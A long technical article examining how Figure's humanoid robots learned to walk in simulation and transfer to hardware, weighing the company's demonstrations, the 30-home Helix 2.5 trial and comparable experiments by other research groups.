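Because training maximises an average, the result depends on how common each kind of robot is in the simulator. Suppose one policy scores 90 on strong robots and 30 on weak ones, while a more careful policy scores 75 on both. If a third of the simulated robots are weak, the careful policy has the higher average, 75 against 70. If only one in twenty is weak, the other policy has the higher average, 87 against 75, although it does badly on every weak robot. Engineers can use older methods to design for the worst case instead, but Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, note that these may not scale well to complex nonlinear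 systems, and a walking humanoid is such a system. A good average also doesn't guarantee safety. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulated environment is arbitrarily close to the real one, yet the policy with the best average breaks a safety limit in reality.

### Too narrow, too wide

For randomization to work reliably, the physical robot has to lie within the range of simulated ones, or close to it. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees this. Wider ranges help with some errors but not with others, for a reason that Cha and colleagues set out mathematically. Any change to a simulated robot's masses, friction or motors has the same effect as leaving the robot alone and adding an extra torque at its joints, one that depends on how the robot is moving:

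nominal robot's response = commanded torque + τ_extra(state, η)

The simulator's equations limit the forms τ_extra can take. If they contain no term for the springiness of a gearbox, randomizing masses and friction can't reproduce it, however wide the ranges. Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights they redraw at random for every attempt. This exposes the policy to kinds of error that the simulator's settings can't produce, and in their tests it made the walk more robust than ordinary randomization did.

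If the ranges are too wide, the policy may walk cautiously on every robot and floor because it has to work on all of them. For example, when a straight leg pushes along its own length, the foot slips unless the coefficient of friction is at least half the step length divided by the hip height. With hips 0.9 metres up, a coefficient of 0.4 allows steps of up to 72 cm, and 0.2 allows only 36 cm. If the training range is extended from 0.4 down to 0.2 and the policy can't detect the friction before it slips, taking 36 cm steps on every floor may earn the highest average reward, because a fall loses so much. Such short steps would also leave little room for the heel strike and toe-off that Figure wanted.

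In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) found that training a controller for a simulated pendulum over a wide range of masses and lengths produced mediocre results, even though the range included the true values. Their simulator had the right equations and only two unknown values, so the result is weak evidence about a robot whose simulator lacks some of the physics.

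Engineers use several methods to keep the robustness without spoiling the gait. Zhang and colleagues start training on a flat floor so the policy can learn the human style, then add rough terrain halfway through the first stage. Cha and colleagues disturb only half of their simulated robots, which they found necessary for a proper gait. Another approach starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy succeeds. Figure has not said whether it used any of these methods or how it chose its ranges.

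### Memory as a way to adapt

The walker in the friction example stays cautious on every floor because it can't distinguish one floor from another. A policy that receives a record of its recent movements can often infer what kind of robot it is running on and adjust. If a knee keeps lagging behind its targets, for example, the motor is probably weak or the load heavy.

Fujinami and colleagues give a two-robot example that is small enough to check by hand. A single number x, which could be the tilt of a body, follows

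xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ

where u is the control and a is 1.1 on one robot and −1.1 on the other. Without control, x grows by 10% at each step on both. Suppose that the controller sees only the current value and responds with u = kx. The first robot is stable only if k lies between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if k lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so no k works for both. But the rule uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁, which uses the previous value, stabilises both. Starting from 1, with nothing before it, the first robot goes through 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75, and the second through −1.1, 1.0, −0.87 and 0.75. The previous value helps because two steps multiply x by a², which is 1.21 on either robot, so the same correction suits both.

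Walking policies use memory in a more elaborate way. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, train two versions of a policy at once. The teacher receives facts that only a simulator can provide, such as the body's mass and the forces on the feet, and a network compresses them into a short list of numbers, z_teacher. The student receives only a history of sensor readings and learns to produce matching numbers by minimising

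‖z_student − z_teacher‖²

Only the student runs on the robot. It never measures its mass directly, but its history can contain much of the same information.

According to Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) in *LocoFormer*, most walking policies use the last few hundred milliseconds of a robot's history, which is enough to adjust to small differences between robots of one design. Their policy can use up to about 18 seconds, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall, so it can adapt within seconds to robots it has never controlled.

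In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that a policy with memory, trained only on randomized simulators, can come close to the best possible performance in reality over a long run. They assume that one of the simulators matches reality exactly and that the system can always get from any state to any other in a limited time. The second assumption doesn't hold for a walking policy that can't get up after a fall. Figure did not say whether its network has memory.

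### The torque loop beneath the policy

Randomization teaches the policy to tolerate inaccurate motors. Figure also makes the motors more accurate with its torque loop, which runs about a thousand times a second. The loop compares the torque at a joint with the commanded torque and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference.

Suppose the command is 60 N·m but gear friction reduces the torque to 54 N·m. If each 1 ms cycle of the loop halves the error, it falls from 6 N·m to below 0.1 N·m in 6 ms. A policy running at 50 Hz issues a new command every 20 ms, so the loop corrects the torque well before the next command. Without the loop, the joint would stay 10% short of the commanded torque for the whole 20 ms, and the policy would have to detect the resulting lag and compensate for it.

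The halving and the 50 Hz are assumptions. Figure did not disclose its policy rate, but published systems suggest a plausible range. The humanoid in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a 50 Hz policy above a 500 Hz joint controller. The robot arm in *Tune to Learn* (2026) has a 50 Hz policy above a 1,000 Hz controller, and TOCABI's policy runs at 125 Hz. Even at 125 Hz, the 8 ms between commands is enough for the invented correction. Figure's later controller, System 0, issues commands at 1,000 Hz according to *Introducing Helix 02*, but it is a different network, so its rate doesn't reveal that of the 2025 policy.

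Correcting torque errors too quickly can keep the torque from settling. If each measurement is one cycle old, a loop that removes half the measured error each cycle still settles, but one that tries to remove all of it makes the torque swing above and below the target indefinitely. Feedback also can't raise the torque above the motor's limit. If the joint can produce at most 54 N·m on a low battery, the torque stays at 54 N·m even when the target is higher.

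The closest published parallel to Figure's loop comes from Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*. They train policies with an idealised motor and then use a 500 Hz controller at each joint to make the real motor move like the ideal one. In their equations, feedback with gain L shrinks a modelling error Δ to

Δ/(1 + L)

so a gain of 9 turns a 10% error into 1%. A humanoid walked this way despite gear ratios of about 500 to 1, which make friction and other motor errors much harder to simulate. Their loop corrects the joint's motion, while Figure's corrects its torque. The difference matters if a leg is heavier than the simulator's model. Exactly the right torque will then move it too slowly, and a torque loop will detect nothing wrong. Errors in mass, foot contact and sensing therefore still have to be covered by the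 policy, which is a good reason for Figure to use both methods. Yamamori and colleagues also kept some randomization for their walking robot.

How well Figure's loop works depends on how the robot measures torque, which Figure did not explain. A sensor on the joint's output detects losses in the gears, but an estimate based only on motor current can miss them.

### Measuring, modelling and correcting

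The main alternative to randomization is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers measure the robot and set the simulator's parameters to match. *Arcadian* (2026), an open-source humanoid project, describes a test bench that connects each type of motor to a second motor through a torque sensor. The ratio of measured to reported torque shows how much of the reported torque the motor delivers, and a run with no load gives its friction and inertia. *Booster Lab* (2026) measured how torque falls with speed and put the resulting limits into the simulator before training.

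Other groups work with the assembled robot. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a robot moves its legs in the air, and a search program adjusts the simulator until the simulated legs follow the same paths. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) goes further by using movements chosen to be especially informative about the unknown values. Neither kind of measurement can correct for an effect that the simulator's equations leave out, but a learned model may help.

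A learned motor model replaces or corrects the equations with a neural network trained on recorded data. The simplest version learns to predict torque from recent joint movements, but it needs reliable torque measurements, which many humanoids can't provide. Fey and colleagues avoid this by learning a correction μ to the commands. If f is the real robot's next state and f_sim the simulator's, training minimises

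‖f(s, a) − f_sim(s, a + μ)‖²

where s is the current state and a the command. They recorded a G1 walking for 6.5 minutes, replayed the commands in simulation in stretches of about half a second, and trained the correction until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. Each replay had to begin with the right force under the feet. Otherwise the network would have learned to compensate for a foot that started 2 mm too high, and not for the motors. They then trained new policies in the corrected simulator without randomizing the robot's own properties, and the resulting running policy used less torque on the real robot.

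Dai and colleagues correct the simulation of the whole robot, not just its motors. They first train a network in simulation to predict the robot's next state, then adjust it with recordings from the real biped and retrain the policy in this adjusted model. The recordings come from several versions of the policy, some with added noise, because data from a single policy covers few situations and the model's predictions elsewhere may be plausible but wrong. The policy also stays fairly close to its original behaviour during retraining, so it seldom strays far from the data. A related method, ASAP, uses real recordings to learn a correction to the robot's actions. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) describes and extends this method.

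All of these methods require time on hardware, and Yamamori and colleagues object that engineers have to repeat the work when motors wear out or a new model arrives. That is a serious burden for a company that hopes to run thousands of robots. A network that tolerates the differences, helped by a loop that corrects each joint as it moves, needs no new data for each robot, but its gait may be more cautious than a closely fitted simulator would allow. Measurement and randomization also work well together, since good measurements allow narrower ranges. Chen and colleagues describe calibration as a usual step before randomization, and Figure may well have measured its motors first, although its post does not mention doing so.

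### What "without additional tuning" leaves out

Figure says its policies transfer to the physical robot "without additional tuning", meaning that nobody adjusts the network after training. This is usually called zero-shot transfer. Other groups have achieved it on humanoids, so the claim is believable, but it leaves out most of the engineering that makes the transfer work.

Before transferring a policy to the robot, engineers had to build the simulated Figure 02, choose its masses and motor properties, and decide which of them to randomize and by how much. They also had to weight the reward terms, select the human examples, and set the strength of the torque loop. Each choice affects whether the policy will work on hardware, and engineers often make such choices after watching an earlier policy fail there. The general recipe for transfer from Aljalbout and colleagues ends with testing the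 policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulation to match what happened, and training again. A policy from the tenth such round still counts as zero-shot, because that network never trained on a robot.

Figure's hiring suggests that the work continues. In an undated advertisement, *Staff Reinforcement Learning Engineer*, the company seeks someone to "identify and close the most important sim-to-real gaps", with experience of tuning training settings and cost functions. The advertisement shows that Figure treats transfer as a job for skilled engineers, but not how it developed the 2025 walk. In its post about the walk, Figure also credits the method with rapid engineering iteration. It has not said how many policies it tried on hardware before the one in the videos, or how many of them led to falls.

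The claim that every robot can use the same network is more informative, because tuning a simulator to one robot would not by itself make a policy work on the others. "No tweaks" refers only to the network, though. Each robot may still need its joint sensors zeroed and its torque measurements calibrated at the factory, so a policy can look robust to differences between robots partly because technicians have already removed many of them.

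## What Figure's own demonstrations show

Figure's evidence that one network can control every robot is the video of ten Figure 02s in its March 2025 post. The video supports transfer across units, but how strongly depends on how Figure chose the robots and the footage, which it did not disclose. In the most favourable case, Figure picked ten robots at random and filmed them once. The video would then be good evidence against a policy that fails on a quarter of all Figure 02s, because ten random robots would all walk only about 6% of the time. But if the policy failed on one robot in twenty, all ten would still walk 60% of the time. Figure hopes to run thousands of robots this way, and that rate would mean 50 failures per thousand. Repeated filming would weaken the evidence further, because even if each robot had a 10% chance of falling during a take, all ten would stay upright in about one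 take in three.

In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, an April 2026 post, Figure says that running more robots for longer exposed failures that were "invisible at a smaller scale". By then it had delivered more than 350 of its third model, Figure 03. It does not say whether any of the failures involved walking. According to the same post, each robot goes through more than 80 functional tests before joining the fleet, including thousands of cycles of squatting, shoulder presses and jogging, and just over 80% of robots pass the end-of-line check on the first attempt. This screening reduces the differences between robots that a policy has to handle. Figure has not said how it screened the ten Figure 02s.

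The video also shows no difficult terrain, and the post has no measurements. Figure says the policy copes with pushes and changes in floor friction, but doesn't say how hard the pushes were or how many the robots withstood. Outsiders may never be able to fill these gaps. According to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, Figure has scrapped most of its Figure 02s by having them jump into an electric arc furnace at a Finnish foundry, using a policy trained on the movements of stunt performers. A small number remain in storage.

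### System 0 and the dishwasher

In January 2026 Figure introduced Helix 02, software that controls the whole body of Figure 03. An earlier version of Helix had controlled only the upper body. Helix 02 has three layers:

- System 2 interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", and passes on a numerical representation of the goal.
- System 1 combines that goal with images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips, and proprioception. It sets targets for every joint, including the legs, 200 times a second.
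- System 0 reads the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. It therefore has five chances to correct the robot's balance before System 1 sends new targets.

Figure trained System 0, a network with 10 million parameters, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of human motion retargeted to the robot's joints. Training took place entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Both the motion collection and the simulation are large compared with those in published work on walking. The *AMP* humanoid learned from about seven minutes of clips, and Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots. Together, 200,000 simulated robots could go through 1,000 hours of motion once in 18 seconds of simulated time.

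Figure also changed the training goal for System 0. In 2025 it wrote a reward specifically for walking, so crouching or reaching would each have needed its own reward. Figure says it trained the System 0 network to track all kinds of human motion instead, without separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. Engineers can then add a movement by adding recordings of it.

The 2025 policy received a velocity and generated the steps itself. In Helix 02, System 1 also sends targets for the legs, so whether the robot lands on its heel presumably depends on both networks. Figure's old and new walks in 2025 both used the Figure 02 robot, but Helix 02 runs a new controller on a new robot, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects. A smooth walk in a 2026 video is therefore not further evidence for the 2025 policy.

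Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. That number measures how much code its engineers no longer have to maintain, not how well the robot moves. The replacement also suggests that hand-written code still controlled some of the robot's movement after the learned walk appeared, although Figure does not say which parts or when it last used that code.

In the main demonstration video of Helix 02, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The run takes four minutes and includes 61 actions, and Figure says no human intervened. The robot carries dishes as it walks. When it has no hand free, it pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with one foot. This is harder than walking in a procession on flat ground because the robot has to start, stop and turn in a confined space, and it can't swing its arms freely while carrying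 a plate. It also has to balance on one leg while it lifts the door with the other.

The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure did not give an error rate or say how many attempts the footage took. It was also unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout, and the dishes were plastic.

Figure doesn't say how many attempts the video took, which matters a great deal in a sequence this long. If each of the 61 actions succeeded 99% of the time and any failure ended the run, the robot would finish 54% of its runs. At 95% per action, it would finish about 4%. Either robot could produce the same four-minute video, but the first would need about two attempts and the second about 23, perhaps a day of filming. Figure says the robot can recover from errors during a run, which would raise both completion rates.

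The kitchen was probably familiar as well. Helix 02 learned its tasks from data collected where the robot would later work, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). A policy trained in one kitchen can learn where the counters are and how much room the robot has to turn.

Figure released *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* a little over a month after the dishwasher video. The robot carries a container under one arm, throws a pillow onto a couch, and side-steps through the gap between the couch and a coffee table while handling objects. Figure says it added these skills with new data and no new algorithms. The side-stepping is useful evidence that the robot can place its feet with some precision, since the narrow gap keeps it from taking a wider step if it loses its balance. But the video again shows success without a count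 of attempts.

### Stairs and a ladder

During all of this walking, System 0, the layer that kept the robot upright, had no cameras, although System 1 did. In the April 2026 post, Figure says System 0 had handled level floors well but had been "blind to the world in front of it". For stairs, ramps and rough ground, engineers had tuned separate modes by hand, and an operator had to step in.

In level walking, a person's toes pass only a centimetre or two above the floor, but a typical step is 17 or 18 cm high. A robot that copies this walk will kick the first step unless it gets a signal to lift its foot sooner. A blind policy could lift its feet high all the time, but then its walk on flat ground would no longer look natural. It could also learn to react after its toe hits the edge, but reacting takes time, and the body is already falling forward by then. An operator could instead supply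 the missing information by switching the robot into a stair mode.

Figure gave System 0 the same information through the cameras in the robot's head. A stereo model turns the camera images into a three-dimensional representation of the surroundings, which the policy receives along with proprioception. Figure trained the new version with RL in simulation on thousands of randomized terrains, including generated staircases, then ran it on real stairs with no further training. Because the policy receives shapes instead of raw images, the simulator presumably did not have to render realistic ones, which would remove one source of the sim-to-real gap.

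Figure's account of the old limits applies to System 0, which is not known to be the same network as the 2025 walking policy. But the 2025 policy also walked blind, and Figure did not mention stairs in its post about it. If Figure had had a blind network that climbed stairs reliably in 2025, it would have had little reason to use hand-tuned modes and operators for stairs a year later, unless System 0 had lost that ability. It is more likely that Figure's learned walking before April 2026 was dependable mainly on level floors.

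Figure's evidence for the new version is weaker than its claims. The company says the robot climbs stairs in varying light with the same human-like gait and recovery it has on flat ground, and that the sim-to-real gap is no longer the bottleneck for this kind of behaviour. Success rates on simulated and real stairs would help measure that gap, but Figure published neither. It also didn't give the range of step heights or the number of staircases, so the post shows that the robot can climb stairs but not how often it falls.

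In August 2026 Adcock released a video of a Figure 03 climbing a short ladder and called the climb "fully autonomous". TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) noted that Figure had published no success rate, test conditions or technical breakdown. It was also unknown how the robot would perform while carrying equipment or in bad weather. humanoid.guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* added that outsiders could not tell how much the set-up had constrained the behaviour. If the ladder always stood in the same place, for example, the robot could have learned a sequence of movements that works for that ladder and few others.

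Even a high success rate on ladders would be weak evidence of how well the robot walks. A climbing robot can hold on with both hands and one foot while it moves the other foot, and it can stop on any rung, so it doesn't have to catch itself at each step as a walking robot does. The hard parts of climbing are gripping the rungs, placing the feet accurately, and sharing the load between arms and legs.

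### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure did publish counts. Adcock (2026) announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them without new training, and posted four hours of video. The robots ran the new Helix 2.5, which Figure had first trained on Index, its large collection of data on human behaviour.

Figure compared two versions of the software, with and without this pretraining, keeping the network architecture, training settings and task-specific data the same. The table gives the counts from Figure's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, as reproduced in Park (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

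| Task | What counted as success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| **All tasks** | | **35 of 420 (8%)** | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

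Reports differ on whether the overall success rate without pretraining was 8% or 9%. Fox gives 8%, while Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, gives 9%. Park explains that Figure itself wrote 9% in its text and 8% in its chart. The counts give 8.3%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, since the version with pretraining succeeded almost seven times as often.

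Figure counted a trial as a failure if the robot only partly finished the task or if a person had to step in for safety. It used one fixed version of the network for each task in all 30 homes, and had collected no data in them. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the task-specific training data. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding without a fixed arrangement. In *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿) describes the evaluation as blind, which normally means that the people scoring a trial do not know which version is running. It also reports that the robots recorded a success in every home.

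"Zero-shot" has a narrower meaning here than it may appear. The homes and objects were new to the robots, which had already trained for tidying, folding and bed-making on data from other places. Salvador notes Figure's own caution that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

Scoring whole tasks understates how reliably the robot does each part. If every toy were equally hard and success with one didn't affect the others, a 40% success rate with 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy. By the same reasoning, 62% with four towels would mean about 89% per towel. This may be why tidying, which repeats a fairly simple action many times, had the lowest score. Whole-task scoring is still the right measure for a household robot, because an owner wants the whole room tidy.

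Two people who work on competing systems thought the result was poor. GeekPark reports that one of them, Sunday Robotics chief executive Tony Zhao, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His own company had reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes. GeekPark warns against a direct comparison because each of those attempts involved one garment, while each of Figure's involved four towels. Even allowing for that, a robot that succeeds 99.1% of the time with one item would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. But Figure's trials also took place in unfamiliar homes and required the robot to put the towels in a basket, so some of the remaining gap may be due to a harder test.

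Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but argued that it proved the approach does not generalise. His definition of generalising, that a system must work in a new place every time, is too demanding. The version without pretraining had the same task-specific data and succeeded 35 times, roughly 200 fewer than the pretrained version, so something that Figure's robots learned from Index carried over to new homes. Zhao's objection is stronger, because a robot that fails almost half its chores needs someone at home to finish them.

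The trial also gives a rare indication of how reliable Helix 02 was. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had trained for the same task on data from the place where Figure tested it. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate with half as much task data. Helix 2.5's rates ranged from 40% to 67%. If Figure scored both versions the same way, Helix 02 must have failed at a household task fairly often, even in familiar surroundings. The dishwasher run was a different and longer task, so this does not give its success rate, but it makes The Decoder's question about the number of attempts seem well founded.

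The trial is less informative about the gait. A robot could pass while shuffling on bent knees, or fail because it dropped a towel even though it walked well. The counts do not separate falls from bad grasps, poor folds and expired time limits. The time limits also did not require the robot to walk fast. It had a minute for each toy, and at 0.2 metres per second, a sixth of the top speed that Fox gives for Figure 03, it could cover 12 metres in that time.

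The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the walk, because it tests pretraining on human behaviour, which affects how the robot finds, approaches and handles objects. If System 0 ran beneath both versions, as it did in Helix 02, they used the same balance controller, and the rise from 35 successes to 237 came from better decisions about where to go and what to do there.

Walking was still part of every task. The robots had to search rooms for toys and move around beds, and when a grasp failed they sometimes backed away, changed their stance and tried again, according to GeekPark. A safety intervention counted as a failure, so in each of the 237 successes a Figure 03 moved around an unfamiliar home and finished its task without needing such an intervention. These results are better evidence of dependable walking than any of the earlier videos, but they come from a later robot with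 later software, and they do not show how often the other 183 trials ended in a fall.

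## What controlled experiments by other groups found

Figure has not published a comparison of its walk with and without the human examples, or with and without the randomized simulator, but other groups have run similar comparisons on other humanoids. Four teams' work is the most useful here because they tested their controllers on physical robots as well as in simulation. *Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of rewarding human-like movement. Cha and colleagues compared their random joint torques with ordinary domain randomization. *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Nal and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 2025) describes a controller trained to cross rough ground without cameras. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes one large network trained to track hundreds of hours of human motion.

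| Team | Robot | Controllers compared | Tests on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedelchev and colleagues | Unitree G1, about 1.3 m tall | Task reward only, clip tracking, style matching | A subset of the walks simulated |
| Cha and colleagues | TOCABI, 1.8 m and 100 kg | Random joint torques, ordinary randomization | Policies that command joint angles and policies that command torques |
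| Wu and colleagues | Digit, a full-size biped | Their training method, rival methods, the manufacturer's controller | More than 12 terrains, with no count of attempts |
| Luo and colleagues | Unitree G1 | One large tracker, other trackers, a walking specialist | 124 movements with the large tracker, one attempt at each |

### Imitating people and keeping balance

Nedelchev and colleagues trained three controllers for the G1 with the same learning algorithm, randomization and schedule of shoves, so any difference between them should come from the reward. The task-only controller was rewarded for following a commanded velocity and penalized for faults such as slipping feet. The tracking controller was also rewarded for matching a human recording frame by frame. The team trained a separate tracking policy for each recording, using the tracking code from BeyondMimic, a 2025 system that teaches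 humanoids recorded movements.

Their own style-matching controller has no recording to keep up with. They first trained a small network on retargeted human walking. From the last half-second of leg movement and the commanded velocity, it predicts what a person's upper body would be doing. Its output is 17 joint angles in the waist, arms and wrists, plus eight properties of the gait, including step length, the pitch of each foot and the share of time with both feet on the ground. The policy then earns

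r = r_task + λ·r_match

where r_match is highest when the robot's movement agrees with the prediction. The weight λ stays at zero until the policy can balance and recover from shoves, and only then rises. The team discards the predictor after training, so the finished controller needs neither a recording nor a clock.

On undisturbed walks in simulation, the style-matching controller moved its upper body much more like the people in the recordings than the task-only controller did. Its error was 0.31, compared with 2.41, on a measure that tolerates small differences in timing. Its gait error was also lower, at 0.21 compared with 0.81. The tracking controller matched the recordings most closely, as expected, because the team scored it against the same recordings it had trained on. All three followed the commanded speed about equally well.

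The ranking changed when the robot was shoved. The tracking controller failed to recover about five times as often as the other two, which were about equally robust, and it did worst against shoves from the side. The recording it follows keeps advancing after a shove, while the style-matching targets depend on the legs' recent motion, so they change when the robot takes a recovery step. Most of the data come from simulation because Nedelchev and colleagues judged it impractical to test every case on hardware, but they report the same pattern on the physical robot.

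Imitation therefore improved the gait, and whether it reduced robustness depended on how the team built the targets. If Figure rewarded its policy for keeping up with a recording, the robot may have gained its heel strikes and arm swing but lost some ability to withstand shoves. That loss may have been small if the reward adapted to the robot's state. Zhang and colleagues also saw better coordination on the full-size Atlas when they added human motion, so the improvement isn't limited to small robots.

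Adversarial motion priors, in which a second network judges whether movement looks human, also avoid the clock, but experiments have found different effects on accuracy. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) compares two controllers trained without human motion to versions of the same controllers with an adversarial prior. The controllers without human motion walked least naturally but held their commanded speed relatively well. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, which tested five gaits on a physical humanoid, instead reports that the prior made walking-type gaits quicker to learn and more accurate.

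The results may differ because removing the prior leaves the policies with different amounts of guidance. Every policy in *Multi-Gait Learning* follows a hand-designed pattern in which the joints swing as sine waves. Without the prior, the policy still has that rather crude pattern to copy, so human examples can improve on it. In the other comparison, a policy without the prior is much freer to choose whatever gait holds its speed best. The benefit in *Multi-Gait Learning* did not extend to running and jumping, where the team left the prior out because it restricted how far the limbs moved.

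The choice of inputs to the judging network affects robustness. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual comparison of poses with a comparison of physical quantities, such as the movement of the centre of mass, momentum and contact forces. Compared with a standard adversarial prior, the resulting controller withstood a 16.7% stronger shove before its success rate dropped to 80%, recovered in about half the time, and followed its commanded speed with 35% less error. However, the reference movements came from an optimisation program, not from recordings of people, so the results don't show that a robot can make these gains while keeping a human-like style.

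Engineers can also give the prior less weight. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) bases only 10% of the reward on style, compared with half in *AMP*, and takes that style from 127 walking clips. Figure's use of human examples could mean anything from a slight influence to strict copying.

### How much variety the simulator needs

Experiments suggest that the amount of variety a policy needs in simulation depends heavily on the robot's motors.

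*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that often failed to walk properly after training with common randomization settings. Static friction is the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move. The team ran the flawed policy on the robot and used the recorded torques to train a motor model for the simulator. Because all the data came from one robot, they suspect the model may apply only to that robot. This would be a serious drawback for a company that wants one policy for its whole fleet.

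Cha and colleagues collected no such data. They tested TOCABI's policies with unfamiliar floor friction, rough terrain, altered robot dynamics and wider randomization than in training. Policies trained with random joint torques were more robust than those trained with ordinary randomization, both in simulation and on the robot. This is the transfer result most relevant to Figure 02, because TOCABI is only about 10 cm taller. But it has little bearing on how natural a walk looks, because the policy moves only the 12 leg joints while a simple controller holds the upper body in a fixed pose.

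Luo and colleagues needed less randomization for the much lighter G1. They varied floor friction, the bounciness of contacts and the trunk's centre of mass, added shoves, and disturbed the movements the policy had to track. They did not vary link masses, motor strength or delays, all of which Cha and colleagues varied widely in their standard policy for TOCABI.

Other teams put more effort into modeling the motors but keep the randomization ranges fairly narrow. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) begins by replaying movements on a G1 and fitting the simulated joints' stiffness, damping, rotor inertia, torque limits and delay to the robot's response. It keeps randomization narrow for the first two phases of training and widens it only in the third. *ASAP* (2025) varies the stiffness of the joint controllers by no more than 7.5%, but varies the delay from 20 to 40 milliseconds.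 *HiLo* (2025) replaces the usual long list of randomized properties with just random torque errors and delays.

The motors are the most likely explanation for these differences. A heavy robot with highly geared joints tends to have more of the gearbox friction and lag that simulators model poorly, while the G1's joints may behave more like simulated ones. Figure 02 weighs 60 to 70 kg, between the weights of the other two robots, and its torque loop should remove some of the motor error. Figure may therefore have managed with narrower ranges than TOCABI needed, but it has not published anything that confirms this.

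Luo and colleagues ran the same 124 movements in simulation and on the robot to measure the gap that remained after transfer. The average position error of the body parts, measured relative to the pelvis, rose only from 22.3 to 25.7 mm. It hardly changed for the upper body (21.8 to 22.2 mm) but almost doubled for the feet (29.0 to 53.7 mm), which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of placing feet precisely in real contact with the ground.

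Of the features Figure wants in its walk, arm swing should transfer well because the arms touch nothing, but heel strike and toe-off involve contact with the ground, where simulation is least accurate. If a quarter of the 53.7 mm error were vertical, that would be about 13 mm, and a person's toes clear the floor by only one or two centimetres. The measurements do not show how much of the transfer is due to randomization, because the policy that ran on the robot was trained with it and there was no version trained without it to compare.

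### Rough ground without human examples

Wu and colleagues trained Digit without any human motion data. Like Dai and colleagues, they used a teacher with full information from the simulator and a student with only the robot's own sensors. They trained both at once, although engineers often train the teacher first. During training, they let the student choose a share of the actions that rose gradually from zero to 20%, so the teacher learned from situations that the student's mistakes had created.

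They tested the students on 4,096 simulated robots with random velocity commands. Their student succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 94% for a student trained in the usual two stages and 74%, 73% and 27% for three other methods. They claim only that their method needed half the training data and about 12 fewer hours of computing than two-stage training, not that its student walks better.

The 27% score is for denoising world model learning, which Cha and colleagues used successfully as the basis of TOCABI's controller. Wu and colleagues explain that they could not reproduce its published performance because details were missing. Cha and colleagues also gave the policy more guidance by combining the method with a formula for where the feet should land. The low score probably reflects how the two teams implemented the method more than any basic weakness in it.

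The physical robot crossed gravel, sand, wet grass and slopes around the Georgia Tech campus, although the policy's training had not included sand or soft soil. It also walked over steps of 7 and 9 cm, about half the height of a normal stair. In one test, Wu and colleagues scattered poppy seeds on a whiteboard to make it slippery. Digit walked across it with their policy but failed with the controller supplied by its manufacturer, Agility Robotics. Ye Zhao, who runs the laboratory, told Georgia Tech (2026) that the new controller had performed better than the manufacturer's.

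This is the closest outside parallel to Figure's comparison of its old and new walks, since both controllers ran on the same robot. It has a similar weakness, because Wu and colleagues do not report how many times either controller attempted the slippery board, or how many trials they ran on the terrains and with shoves from a stick. The tests therefore show what the robot can do but not how reliably.

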